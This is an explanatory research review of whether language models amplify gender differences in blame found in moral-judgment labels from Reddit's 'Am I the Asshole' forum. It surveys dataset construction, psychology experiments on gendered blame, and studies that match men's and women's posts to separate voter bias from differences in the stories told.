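# Whether and why language models amplify gendered blame in moral judgment labels

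## What are moral judgment labels, and what would it mean to amplify their gender pattern?

Moral judgment labels are human verdicts on who was at fault in a described situation. Researchers pair them with the descriptions to train or test language models. People sometimes blame men and women at different rates when judging everyday conflicts, and that difference passes into the labels. Bias amplification means that a model's own verdicts differ by gender more than the labels do.

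Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, gave four language models a story about a man who refuses to move near his boyfriend's university because the degree seems unlikely to justify the higher rent and the student debt. All four answered that he was not at fault. In a second version, the man did the same thing but the boyfriend was a girlfriend, and three of the four models answered that he was at fault. One model's stated reason was that he had put his own finances ahead of her "educational goals and aspirations".

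The man is the narrator, who tells the story and asks for judgment, and his partner is the counter-party. The models had to judge only the narrator, but their verdict on him changed when the edit changed his partner's gender. The edit also turned a same-sex couple into a different-sex one, and a single example cannot separate the effects of those two changes. The paper's title refers to the women-are-wonderful effect, psychologists' name for a tendency to evaluate women more favourably than men on social and moral traits.

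### How a quarrel becomes a label

The story comes from "Am I the Asshole" (AITA), a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Commenters answer with one of five codes, which *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) defines. YTA ("you're the asshole") means that only the narrator is at fault, and NTA ("not the asshole") means that only the other party is. ESH ("everyone sucks here") means that both sides are at fault, NAH ("no assholes here") means that neither is, and INFO means that the post leaves out too much to decide. Other users vote the comments up or down. Eighteen hours after the post is submitted, the code in the top-voted comment becomes the official verdict and appears on the post as a tag called its flair (Xi and Singh, 2023, *The Blame Game*).

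A flair records the verdict of the most popular comment rather than a count of opinions. In Xi and Singh's sample post, the narrator had told their parents that a sister was staying up late with her tablet. One commenter blamed the sister, who had ignored repeated warnings, while another blamed the narrator for undermining her trust. The flair recorded the verdict against the sister, so anyone who downloads only the flair won't see that commenters disagreed.

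Researchers have chosen a post's label in different ways. Xi and Singh used the flair, but only for posts with at least 50 top-level comments (direct replies to the post), most of which agreed with it. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) ignored the flair and used the most frequent code in the top-level comments, while also keeping the full tally. In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) kept each commenter's YTA or NTA as a separate label, about 210,000 labels from 13,000 people, arguing that majority voting silences groups with few members among the commenters.

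These choices considerably affect the measured rate of blame. Sachdeva and van Nuenen took the top comment on each of 10,826 posts from late 2022 and early 2023, and found 17% YTA and 76.4% NTA. Lourie and colleagues counted individual comments from 2018 and 2019, and found that 29.8% blamed only the author and 54.4% blamed only the other party. The forum may have changed in between, but counting only the top comment would also be expected to reduce the share of a minority view. The narrator was at fault in about 38% of the posts that passed Xi and Singh's filters. If filtering and counting can change the overall rate of blame this much, they could also change the difference between men and women.

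Researchers usually then reduce the codes to two classes, though practice varies here too. Xi and Singh coded YTA as 1 and NTA as 0 and discarded everything else. Sharma and colleagues instructed each model to answer YTA if the narrator alone or everyone was at fault, and NTA if the narrator was innocent or nobody was to blame. In the case of the man who would not move, GPT-5 mini was one of the three models whose answer changed, and its explanation for YTA was that both partners were at fault. Xi and Singh would have treated that verdict as an ESH and discarded it. A change from "not at fault" to "at fault" may therefore mean no more than that the model went from clearing the narrator to dividing the blame.

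Many datasets also keep only the posts on which people agreed. Sharma and colleagues required 70% consensus on YTA or NTA to keep ambiguous stories out of the comparison. But gender probably has the least influence on verdicts in clear-cut cases. Their results weakly support this, since human agreement averaged roughly 84 to 87% on posts where a change of gender changed a model's verdict, and about 88% on the others.

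### The main collections

Scruples holds 32,766 AITA anecdotes with 626,714 individual judgments, though the median anecdote has only eight. Its companion set, Dilemmas, pairs 10,000 short actions taken from those posts, and paid crowd workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. In one pair, all five workers thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

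*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples. Its commonsense morality section combines about 10,000 scenarios of a sentence or two, which crowd workers wrote for the benchmark, with about 11,000 longer ones from Reddit. The Reddit posts needed at least 100 votes and 95% agreement, a much stricter filter than Sharma and colleagues applied. The task is to predict whether the first-person character clearly should not have acted that way.

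Delphi is a model that takes a short description of an act and returns a moral judgment on it (killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay). In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments. About 1.5 million come from an earlier dataset, Social Chemistry, and the rest from three smaller ones, including the commonsense part of ETHICS. The judges were mostly educated, white crowd workers in the United States. The collection also draws indirectly on Reddit, because Social Chemistry drew on the Scruples data, as Plepi and colleagues note.

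Many of the short crowd-written items, such as "driving a friend to the airport", don't mention gender, so they can't be used to compare how men and women are judged. AITA narrators often give their age and sex in a tag such as "[25f]", which a simple text search can find. This is a large part of why research on gendered blame relies so heavily on that one forum.

### How labels meet a model

In the most direct case, the labels are training targets. Developers show the model texts with their labels and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. Delphi is the clearest example. Its answers agreed with the crowd workers' on 92.8% of held-out items from the Norm Bank. Hendrycks and colleagues tuned several smaller models on ETHICS in the same way, and one of them, RoBERTa-large, reached 90.4% accuracy on the ordinary commonsense test. For a model like this, "its labels" refers to a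 specific file, and anyone who has the file can count the men and women in it.

A chat assistant, by contrast, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, much of it from the web (pretraining), and its developers then tune it on instructions and preferences (post-training). If the pretraining text includes AITA threads, the forum's verdicts appear there only as words in comments, among arguments and jokes, and not as official answers paired with each story. Outsiders usually cannot establish how much of this text a given model was trained on. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose posts that should postdate the training data of the models they tested, though they concede that not every developer had published the dates. This precaution guards against a model reproducing the verdict on a particular thread, but it does not remove whatever the model may have learned from the forum's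 earlier years.

Researchers can also use labels just to evaluate models, without training the models to match them. Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared seven models with Reddit this way. GPT-4's totals came closest, with 75% NTA against Reddit's 76.4%, while Llama 2 7B blamed the narrator in 79.2% of posts. But post by post, GPT-4's agreement with Reddit was only 0.34 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two sets of verdicts can have nearly the same totals and still disagree about who was wrong in many stories, and comparing totals for men and women can hide the same kind of disagreement. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios.

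Most current assistants fall under pretraining or yardstick, and often both. So the claim that an assistant "amplifies the bias in its labels" can mislead, because it suggests that the model was trained on the verdicts and then made their gender pattern worse. A yardstick comparison can establish only that the model's gender difference is larger than the one in a chosen set of human verdicts. The excess might come from forum text, post-training, or another source.

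### Skew, gap and amplification

Three quantities are easy to confuse. *Label skew* is the difference between the share of men and the share of women labeled at fault, whatever the cause. One can compute it from the data without running a model.

The *counterfactual gap* is the difference between the verdicts that the same judge, whether a person or a model, gives to a story and its gender swap. A gender swap is a rewrite that changes the gender of one or both parties and leaves the rest alone. For example, one AITA narrator complains about a partner who drops used contact lenses around the home. Sharma and colleagues' rewrites change "boyfriend" to "girlfriend" and "28m" to "28f" but keep the other details the same.

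*Bias amplification* means that the model's gender difference is larger than the one in the human baseline. That baseline can be the human labels or new human judgments on comparable cases.

Any one of these can occur without the others. The figures below are invented, and each row gives the number of narrators at fault in 100 stories by men and 100 by women.

| What is present | Human labels | Model, stories as written | Model, narrators' genders swapped |
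|---|---|---|---|
| Label skew only | men 40, women 20 | men 40, women 20 | men's stories 40, women's stories 20 |
| Counterfactual gap only | men 30, women 30 | men 30, women 30 | men's stories 20, women's stories 40 |
| Bias amplification only | men 30, women 30 | men 40, women 30 | men's stories 40, women's stories 30 |

Skew can occur on its own. Suppose the men in the sample had broken more promises and commenters blamed them for it. The model's verdicts match the commenters', and swapping the genders does not change the model's verdicts.

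The row with only a counterfactual gap shows the bias that is hardest to detect. The model judges male narrators more harshly for the same conduct, but the men describe milder conduct, and the two effects cancel. An auditor who looked only at the totals would find no difference between men and women. If the men's stories were given female narrators, ten of the thirty at-fault verdicts would disappear.

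Amplification alone could occur if a model judged unpaid debts more harshly than the commenters did, in a sample where more of the men owed money. If blame rates for men and women differed by ten points in the model's verdicts and by zero in the labels, a comparison of rates would flag amplification, even though gender never entered into any verdict. Some people would hesitate to call this bias.

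When people say that models exaggerate human prejudice against men, they presumably mean that a change of gender moves a model's verdict further than it would move a person's, which is a narrower claim than that last row. Showing this requires measuring the counterfactual gap for the model and for people, ideally on the same stories, but most studies measure only the model's. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 misconduct scenarios with the help of language models. They gave ten models each scenario with a male wrongdoer and with a female one, and found harsher responses to the men. They collected no human verdicts, so the gap they found cannot be evidence of amplification. Sharma and colleagues did start from posts that people had judged, but Reddit's users saw each story only as its narrator wrote it. The crowd workers who later read a sample of the rewrites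 rated how natural and coherent they were but did not judge who was at fault.

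## Do people blame men and women differently in controlled experiments?

Sometimes they do, but which gender gets more blame depends on what the person did and to whom. Psychologists have measured the counterfactual gap in people, mostly with short invented stories. Participants fairly consistently protect women from harm and more readily see men as the cause of it. They are less consistent when they blame someone for a particular act. Some experiments found harsher judgments of men, several found no difference, and a few found harsher judgments of women.

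Participants usually read about other people's conduct, so no narrator asks for a verdict. The wrongdoer is the closest equivalent to the narrator, and the person harmed is the closest equivalent to the counter-party. Several experiments report results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

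### When the wrongdoer's gender changes

Moral typecasting theory gives one reason to expect harsher judgments of men. It holds that people who witness harm cast one person as the agent who causes it and another as the victim, and then struggle to see either person in the other role. Reynolds, Howard and colleagues (2020), in *Man up and take it*, argued that gender biases how people assign these roles. They ran six studies in four countries, with a total of 3,137 participants. In one, participants who watched animated shapes tended to see the shape doing harm as male and the shape being harmed as female. In another, participants prescribed harsher punishment for an ambiguous joke at work when a man had made it.

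Only the second of those results concerns blame. Because men commit most physical violence, a person could reasonably guess that an unidentified aggressor is male and still punish a man and a woman equally for the same act.

Other research supports the punishment result. *Gender Vilification Gap* (2017), a research poster, reports harsher treatment of male perpetrators when participants could set a fine of up to $10,000. In their review *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm* (2024), Graso and Reynolds cite several mock-jury experiments in which participants treated male defendants more harshly, and they describe the courtroom findings as well replicated. They also cite evidence from real courts, where men receive longer sentences even after researchers account for the severity of the crime and the defendant's record. But researchers can't hold the story fixed in real cases, and two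 burglaries of equal legal severity may still differ in ways that matter to a judge. Tania Reynolds co-wrote both the typecasting paper and the review, and the review's aim was to document biases against men, so it is not a neutral survey of the literature.

Sexual offences produce some of the clearest gaps. In *Is It Harassment?*, 91 lawyers and 120 students judged a case of sexual harassment. Average blame for the perpetrator was 4.12 when a man harassed a woman and 3.45 when a woman harassed a man. Nearly all of this gap came from the students, whose averages were 4.17 and 3.13, while the lawyers' were 4.05 and 3.86. Perhaps legal training leads people to apply the same definition to both cases. But every case paired a man with a woman, so changing the perpetrator's gender also changed the victim's, and the effects of the two changes cannot be separated. *Minimization of Male Suffering*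 has the same limitation. Its participants recommended stronger punishment for men who sexually coerced women than for women who sexually coerced men, but they did not do so for a comparison offence, which is evidence against a general readiness to punish men more.

*Gender Stereotypes and Perceptions of Stranger Violence*, the experiment whose answers look most like AITA's codes, found that neither the perpetrator's gender nor the victim's had a significant effect on who was blamed. Participants read about a violent incident between strangers and said who was to blame. Of the participants, 61.2% blamed only the perpetrator, 26.0% blamed both parties, 9.3% blamed only the victim and 3.5% blamed nobody.

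Capraro and Sippel (2017), in *Gender differences in moral judgment and the evaluation of gender-specified moral agents*, asked whether people think women should behave differently from men in three moral dilemmas, and found no statistically significant difference in any of them. This counts against the idea that people assign men and women different duties in such cases. It doesn't show that people blame them equally, because someone can hold both to the same rule and still blame one more for breaking it.

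A third null result comes from *Experiment 3*, in which 100 people read about side effects of a person's actions and judged men and women alike on intention and blame. The sample is too small to settle much. *Moral Goodness is Gendered* (2026) calculated that it would need 394 people per version of a story for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.20.

Researchers asked 1,604 participants to rate the morality of the average man or the average woman from 0 to 100. Participants then learned that this person had done one bad thing, such as stealing from the tip jar at a coffee shop, and rated the person again. The researchers used 14 acts that earlier raters had considered neither typically male nor typically female. Before the bad act, women's ratings were 8.5 points higher than men's (d = 0.50). Afterwards, ratings fell by 34.3 points for women and 28.5 for men (d = 0.25 for the difference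 between the falls). The result is hard to classify because women lost more points but were still rated about 2.7 points higher than men.

*Moral Goodness is Gendered* concludes that the same transgression lowers a woman's moral standing more than a man's. Women's ratings did fall further, but they started so much higher that they still ended between two and three points above men's. The same results could therefore be used to show bias against women, by reporting the change, or bias in their favour, by reporting the final score. Neither figure measures how people judged the theft itself. Some of the extra fall may also come from women's higher starting point, because if people think much the same of anyone who steals, whoever was rated higher beforehand will fall further.

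### When the harmed person's gender changes

In *Moral Chivalry*, FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues (2016) began with the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a bystander in front of a runaway trolley would save other people on the track. They asked 50 participants whether they would push a man or a woman, and 88% chose the man.

The effect nearly vanished when participants did not have to choose between a man and a woman. In the follow-up, each of 152 people read about either a man, a woman or a person of unstated gender, and rated on a ten-point scale how willing they were to push that person. The averages were 3.3 for the man, 3.0 for the woman and 4.3 for the person of unstated gender. FeldmanHall and colleagues report a significant effect of the bystander's gender and conclude that people were less willing to push a woman than a man. But the gap between the man and the woman is only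 about an eighth of a standard deviation. Most of the variation comes from the person of unstated gender, and chivalry does not explain why participants were more willing to push that person than a man.

A forced choice between a man and a woman brings a rule like "women and children first" to mind, but reading about only one of them may not. This difference matters for any comparison with AITA, where commenters see only one version of a story.

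The third experiment used real pain and money. FeldmanHall and colleagues gave 57 people £20 each and told them that whatever they kept could grow up to tenfold. In each of 20 rounds, participants could give up as much as £1 to reduce an electric shock to someone they watched on video. Those who saw a woman kept £8.76 on average, and those who saw a man kept £12.54, a large difference (d = 0.82). With so few people, the estimate is imprecise, and a true effect from about 0.3 to 1.4 would fit the data. The researchers matched the videos for visible pain but used only one man and one woman, so participants may have responded to something other than gender. An online version of the task gave the same result.

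The preference for saving women is probably the best-replicated finding in this field, and much larger samples support it, at least when people see both options. In the Moral Machine, an online survey, people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) includes its results for dilemmas that required choosing between men and women. In dilemmas without a traffic signal, respondents spared the car's passengers in 19% of about 19,700 decisions when the passengers were men, and in 51% of about 19,800 when they were women. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, with 326 responses, the figures were 14% and 55%. Graso and Reynolds also cite a virtual-reality version of the trolley problem in which participants sacrificed men more often than women.

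That finding is about whom people are willing to hurt, which is different from whether they blame someone else more for hurting a woman. Reynolds and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on blame. In their fifth study, participants thought managers who fired an employee were less moral when the employee was a woman. Only the gender of the counter-party, the employee, changed. This result is relevant to language models because Sharma and colleagues found that the counter-party's gender affected their models' verdicts more than the narrator's did. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, have since tested ten models on dilemmas about harming a man or a woman.

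### When the relationship changes

The most complete experiment on how two people's genders combine to affect blame used office scenarios and found more blame for women. In *Gender biases in attributions of blame for workplace mistreatment*, Zedlacher and Yanagida (2023) showed videos to 880 working Austrians. In one story, an employee under pressure from a customer insults a colleague who has not finished a sales list. In the other, an employee declines a colleague's lunch invitation, claiming other plans, then posts a photo of a lunch with the customers. Eight professional actors played the parts, and the researchers recombined the clips so that men and women appeared in both roles.

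Overall, viewers were angrier at women who mistreated a colleague than at men who did, with anger averaging 2.33 against 1.82 on a five-point scale. The difference arose when a woman was left out of lunch. Viewers' anger averaged 2.79 when a woman excluded her and 1.59 when a man did, a gap of about one standard deviation, and they thought the woman who excluded her had acted with more intent. In the insult story, the insulter's gender made no significant difference to anger or perceived intent. When the mistreated colleague was a man, the offender's gender made no difference in either story.

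Viewers also blamed the excluded woman. They were more inclined to call her oversensitive when a man had left her out (1.95) than when a woman had (1.40). So when a man snubbed a female colleague, people were less angry with him and more critical of her than when a woman did.

The researchers dropped about a fifth of the responses, mainly because those viewers did not rate the insulter as angry. This may have hidden a gender gap in blame for the insult, because the remaining sample would be biased if people read anger differently in men's and women's faces.

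Gender bias can also reverse direction when people judge someone who defies authority. PsyPost's *Neurolinguistic priming reveals contrasting gender biases in Republicans and Democrats* describes an experiment in which Republicans judged women who defied authority more harshly than men who did, and Democrats did the opposite. The Republicans' bias disappeared when the sentence revealed the protagonist's gender later. A single human baseline for this kind of conflict would average two opposite biases, and its size would depend on how many Republicans and Democrats the researcher recruited.

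The evidence on partners is thinner and concerns victims more than culprits. Graso and Reynolds report that men whose female partners are violent towards them face ridicule, doubt and minimization. They also describe research in which people felt more sympathy for women who disclosed poor treatment by a same-gender friend than for men who did. Neither result shows how much people would blame the violent partner or the bad friend in a matched pair of stories.

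The experiments described here mostly involve strangers, bystanders and co-workers. None tests whether people judge a neglectful parent, a selfish spouse or an affair differently when the genders are swapped. These subjects are common on AITA, and the office results give reason not to assume that a bias against male strangers carries over to them. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, 2024) studied the forum partly because invented vignettes may miss the complexity of real conflicts.

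### Rival explanations and their predictions

Psychologists have proposed several reasons for these gaps. They overlap, but they make different predictions about who should receive more blame.

| Explanation | Central idea | Prediction for a wrongdoer | Prediction for a harmed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women-are-wonderful effect | People evaluate women more favourably than men | A woman gets the benefit of the doubt for most acts | A woman attracts more sympathy |
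| Benevolent sexism | Women are pure and good, and need protection | Leniency for women who fit the ideal | Hurting a woman is worse, above all to judges who hold these beliefs |
| Moral typecasting | Men fit the role of agent and women the role of victim | More blame for men, mainly where there is clear harm | People recognize a woman's suffering sooner |
| Social role theory | The division of labour creates expectations of each gender | Blame depends on whether the act fits the role | The gap shrinks as men's and women's roles converge |
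| Backlash | People punish women who break a caring role | More blame for women who are cold or exclude others | No general prediction |

In 1994, Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic described the women-are-wonderful effect, the tendency to view women more favourably than men. The accepted view at the time was that people see men more positively. The tendency has replicated well, including with indirect measures of attitude. In *Moral Goodness is Gendered*, 492 people rated the average woman as more moral than the average man (d = 0.76). The advantage also appeared in the tip-jar experiment, but not for fictional characters. There is evidence that the effect is weaker in countries with more gender equality, as social role theory would predict.

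A good opinion of women in general does not guarantee leniency towards a particular woman, and liking does not fully explain the shock experiment. A separate group of 50 people rated the man in the video as more attractive and approachable than the woman, yet participants paid more to spare her. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked another 352 people about possible motives. They believed that society finds it less acceptable to hurt a woman for money (d = 0.37) and that men tolerate pain better (d = 0.98), but their own emotional aversion to the scenario was the same whether it involved a man or a woman. This suggests people were following a norm about protecting women more than a stronger gut reaction. That fits benevolent sexism, although asking people what society accepts does not show whether they hold the belief themselves.

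High expectations of women can explain both backlash and the women-are-wonderful effect, even though the two seem contradictory. If people expect women to be kind, they will think better of an average woman and be more disappointed by an unkind one. Kennedy, McDonnell and Stephens (2016) apply this reasoning to professional misconduct, arguing that if people hold women to a stricter ethical standard than men, they may also punish them more severely for the same violation. The tip-jar result fits this account, since opinions of women started higher and dropped further.

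The lunch experiment only partly supports backlash. Leaving a colleague out is a failure of warmth, so a woman who does it should attract more anger than a man, whatever the colleague's gender. Viewers reacted that way only when the colleague was another woman. Zedlacher and Yanagida point to a narrower stereotype, that women are out to get other women. *Behind Closed Doors* offers a related idea, that people think women do unkind things where nobody can see them. This fits the lunch story, which involves concealment, better than the insult, which happens in the open, but it also doesn't explain why viewers weren't angrier at the woman when the colleague was a man.

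What the act involves probably also matters. *Women's bodies are moralised more than men's* reports that American participants saw a wide range of behaviour involving the body as more of a moral issue for women than for men, but found no such difference for behaviour unrelated to bodily autonomy. General goodwill towards women would not produce this pattern. Social role theory and benevolent sexism fit it more easily, since both allow for the possibility that people police women in some areas and favour them in others.

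Graso and Reynolds add an evolutionary explanation, in which groups that protected women had more children and grew faster. If this is right, the preference for saving women should fade once they are past childbearing age. Their review cites one study in which it disappeared for people older than middle age, and another in which the extra pity for women in pain disappeared when the sufferers were elderly. But in the 326-response experiment in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, participants spared elderly male passengers in a car 19% of the time and elderly female passengers 55%, nearly the same gap as for younger adults. That result better fits a learned norm of protecting women, which would apply at any age.

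## How skewed are Reddit's verdicts, and does the skew show bias?

The verdicts on AITA are skewed against men. In the largest AITA sample with known genders, voters judged about 31% of male narrators to be at fault, compared with about 17% of female narrators. Voters may judge men more harshly for the same conduct, or men may post about worse conduct. The most careful attempt to separate these explanations found that differences in the stories account for much of the gap, but it could not rule out a moderate bias against men.

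### How large is the skew?

*Modeling the boundaries of social norms online* (De Candia, 2021) collected about 10,000 AITA posts from 2014 to 2019 whose narrators gave their age and gender, and tallied the codes in the comments. YTA made up 25.0% of the codes under men's posts and 23.1% of those under women's. The difference is tiny, though chance alone would rarely produce it in a sample this large. The tally seems to count each code once per post, however many commenters used it. A single dissenting YTA would then count as much as a thousand, which could hide most of a real difference in verdicts.

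Xi and Singh found a larger difference in the 13,935 posts in their collection that gave the genders of the people involved. They report that men were 53% more likely to be blamed, but they also call this figure a log odds ratio. A log odds ratio of 0.53 would mean that men's odds of blame were about 70% higher than women's, so the size of the gap is somewhat uncertain.

Xi and Singh also conclude that men receive more blame both as narrators and as counter-parties. These two findings are less separate than they appear. They kept only YTA and NTA verdicts, so in a quarrel between a man and a woman, clearing one means blaming the other. If women who complain about men are cleared more often than men who complain about women, male counter-parties must be blamed more often than female ones. Xi and Singh also pooled the two roles in a single test. They write in their methods section that they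 extracted gender only for narrators because counter-parties were too difficult to identify, which is hard to reconcile with a claim about counter-parties.

Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021), in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, looked at two other forums, r/relationships and r/relationship_advice, where people ask for advice. Both require posters to put their age and gender in the title, which means far fewer posts drop out for lack of a gender tag. On r/relationships, about 35% of men's posts and 27% of women's received a negative judgment, in a sample of more than 500,000.

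However, these forums don't use AITA's codes, so a model had to infer the labels from comments. Botzer and colleagues trained a classifier, Judge-BERT, on AITA comments to recognize whether a comment blames the poster, then ran it on the top-scoring comment below each post. It was right about 89% of the time on AITA. If its mistakes fell equally on men's and women's posts, the measured gap would be smaller than the real one. But its mistakes may depend on gender. "Daughter" was among the ten words most characteristic of blaming comments on AITA, and a classifier that had learned such associations could mislabel comments containing those words. The researchers could not confirm at first that Judge-BERT worked on other forums. A later version of the paper added a check by human annotators, according to the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Analysis of Moral Judgment on Reddit*.

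Botzer and colleagues describe the effect of gender as minimal, based on a phi of only 0.09 on r/relationships. Phi measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and it can be low even when a difference matters in practice. Here it corresponds to a gap of eight percentage points, or odds of blame that were 46% higher for men.

The largest skew comes from Betti and colleagues, who gathered 33,421 AITA posts from 2014 to 2020 with a known verdict and a narrator of known gender. They counted ESH as at fault and NAH as not at fault, and found an odds ratio of 2.21. One can derive the rates behind that ratio from the paper's totals. Women wrote 21,612 of the posts and men the other 11,809, and 7,269 narrators were at fault. If *m* and *w* are the shares of men and women at fault, then:

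11,809*m* + 21,612*w* = 7,269

[*m* / (1 − *m*)] ÷ [*w* / (1 − *w*)] = 2.21

The solution is roughly *m* = 0.31 and *w* = 0.17, a gap of 14 percentage points. Betti and colleagues say men are about twice as likely to receive a negative verdict, but 2.21 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the rates is closer to 1.8.

| Source | Forum | Men at fault | Women at fault | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
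| Betti and colleagues | AITA | 31% (derived) | 17% (derived) | 2.21 |
| Xi and Singh | AITA | not reported | not reported | 1.5 or 1.7, depending on the reading |
| Botzer and colleagues | r/relationships | 35% | 27% | 1.46 |
| Botzer and colleagues | r/relationship_advice | 33% | 27% | 1.36 |

The rows may differ as much because of the studies' methods as because of the forums. For example, Xi and Singh discarded ESH verdicts, while Betti and colleagues counted them as blame. But every row shows a skew in the same direction, and Betti and colleagues found it across topics and age groups.

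### Harsher judges or worse stories?

Gender can affect a verdict in two ways. Voters might see "28m" in a post and judge the narrator more harshly than they would have judged "28f". Or the narrator's gender might affect the rest of the post, and voters might respond only to that. Both create label skew, but only the first creates a counterfactual gap, so only that part of the skew is comparable to a model's reaction to a gender swap.

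Men and women get into different situations, choose differently which ones to share with strangers, and may describe the same event differently. According to Betti and colleagues, De Candia and co-authors suggested in a 2022 paper that men may be more comfortable posting about controversial behaviour, while women may post stories in which they are clearly innocent because they want validation. Betti and colleagues add that women tend to be more averse to risk and to use online groups for support, whereas men more often use them to get information. If so, men might post weak cases that women would keep to themselves.

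The narrator's wording probably affects verdicts too. Xi and Singh found that narrators were more likely to be blamed when their sentences cast them as the person acting, and less likely when the sentences cast them as the person acted upon. Earlier Reddit research cited by Betti and colleagues found that women more often describe their experiences as things that happened to them. "I shouted at her" and "we ended up in a shouting match" could describe the same event. If men more often write the first version, they could be blamed more even if they behaved no worse and the judges were unbiased.

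Xi and Singh tried to compare men and women in similar situations by replacing gendered words in post titles with "someone" and then grouping posts with similar titles. This gave 47 groups of at least 50 posts, and gender was strongly associated with blame in six of them. Those six were most commonly about family and intimate relationships. But a title like "AITA for snitching on my sister?" omits most of what a voter needs to know, so two posts in the same group could describe very different conduct. Xi and Singh call this analysis "more suggestive than conclusive".

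### How Betti and colleagues matched the stories

In an ideal experiment, voters would see the same post with a randomly assigned gender. Researchers can't do that on Reddit, so Betti and colleagues looked for pairs of real posts, one by a man and one by a woman, that told nearly the same story.

They first added up the votes for comments that blamed the narrator and the votes for comments that did not. The side with more votes became the post's verdict. This method uses far more opinions than the official flair does.

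Next, they deleted the gender tags and trained a language model called BERT to estimate the probability that a man had written each post. This probability is a propensity score. Pairing posts with similar scores avoids comparing a story that almost only men tell with one that almost only women tell.

Their first version of the model relied too heavily on a few words. In one post, the narrator wondered whether to skip the funeral of a father who had thrown him out at 18. The model gave a 96% probability that the narrator was male, but this fell to 5% when the researchers changed "wife" to "husband". They therefore trained a new version, randomly swapping the gendered words half the time. Its estimates for the same post were 26% with "wife" and 25% with "husband". (The example is from an earlier version of Betti and colleagues' paper.)

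They then used another model to turn each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts about similar events are close together. Two posts could be paired only if their embeddings were close enough, their propensity scores were similar, they had the same topic, and their narrators were within five years of each other in age. An algorithm chose the set of pairs with the smallest total distance, using each post at most once.

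Some of the matches are close. In one pair, a 17-year-old boy refuses to lend his mother money because she already owes him a large sum, and an 18-year-old woman refuses her mother $100 for a relative's luggage after an earlier loan. All three raters called the stories very similar.

For each pair, the researchers scored an at-fault verdict as 1 and a not-at-fault verdict as 0, subtracted the woman's score from the man's, and averaged the results. They had 699 pairs when they capped the distance between embeddings at 0.25. Men were judged at fault 6 percentage points more often than women, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 10 points. The odds ratio was 1.52, down from 2.21.

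Those two results imply that roughly 20% of the men and 14% of the women in the matched pairs were judged at fault. Matching therefore removed more than half of the 14-point gap, mainly by lowering the men's rate from about 31% to 20%. This is good evidence that what people post contributes to the gap. Many of the men's stories that drew the most blame apparently had no close counterpart among the women's.

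The remaining six points could come from biased voters or from poor matches. Five raters familiar with AITA examined a random sample of 100 pairs, with three raters reading each pair. Their standard was strict. For example, they agreed to treat yelling at a friend at home and doing so in a restaurant as dissimilar. They rated 63 pairs as similar. In those, men were judged at fault 3 points more often than women, which is not statistically significant. In the other 37, the gap was 30 points. Betti and colleagues conclude that poor matches produced the remaining gap and that the forum's judgments show no gender bias.

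### Does the matching show that there is no bias?

The forum's raw gap of 14 points doesn't show bias. The conclusion depends on the comparison of similar pairs, and 63 pairs are too few to distinguish no bias from a bias as large as the entire raw gap. The 95% confidence interval for those pairs runs from 10 points in men's favour to 16 points against them, which includes both possibilities.

The 100 hand-checked pairs also look unlike the rest. Their overall gap was about 13 points, more than double the 6 points across all 699 pairs. If 37% of all the matches were poor and had a true gap of 30 points, they alone would add 11 points to the average. The good matches would then have to favour men by about 8 points to bring the average down to 6, which nobody has suggested. More likely, the sample happened to contain poor matches with an unusually large gap.

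Some evidence still supports the researchers' explanation. The gap was much larger in the dissimilar pairs than in the similar ones, and the confidence intervals barely overlap. The raters also scored, on a five-point scale, how far each narrator had caused the events. Men and women scored about the same in the similar pairs, but men scored about half a point higher in the dissimilar ones. Narrators whom the forum found at fault also scored higher. These results are what one would expect if the men in the dissimilar pairs had started a conflict and the women had been drawn into one.

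The raters could see the narrators' genders, and moral typecasting theory predicts that people more readily see men as the cause of harm. If this had affected the ratings, the men should have scored higher in the similar pairs too, but they did not score significantly higher there.

Betti and colleagues also point out that the gap was not significant when they required closer matches. But they found fewer than 120 pairs below a distance of 0.20, and an effect of six points can easily go undetected in a sample that small. It is also unclear whether smaller distances meant better matches. Among the pairs that the raters checked, the researchers found no significant relationship between distance and how similar the raters judged the pairs to be.

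The full set of 699 pairs probably gives a better idea of the possible bias. If the remaining differences between the stories made men look worse, as the researchers argue, the true effect of a narrator's gender is likely below six points, and ten points is a reasonable ceiling. So for stories that both men and women tell, the evidence fits anything from no bias to a bias of about ten points against men. The paper's title, which states that moral judgments online "are not biased by gender", is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

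#### Stories about friendship and relationships

The researchers acknowledge one exception, the topic they call "friendship and relationships", where men received significantly more negative verdicts than women with similar stories. This topic accounted for most of the six-point gap. Family stories, which supplied the most pairs, showed no significant difference. Two of the other topics had only 29 and 16 pairs, so their near-zero results are very weak evidence.

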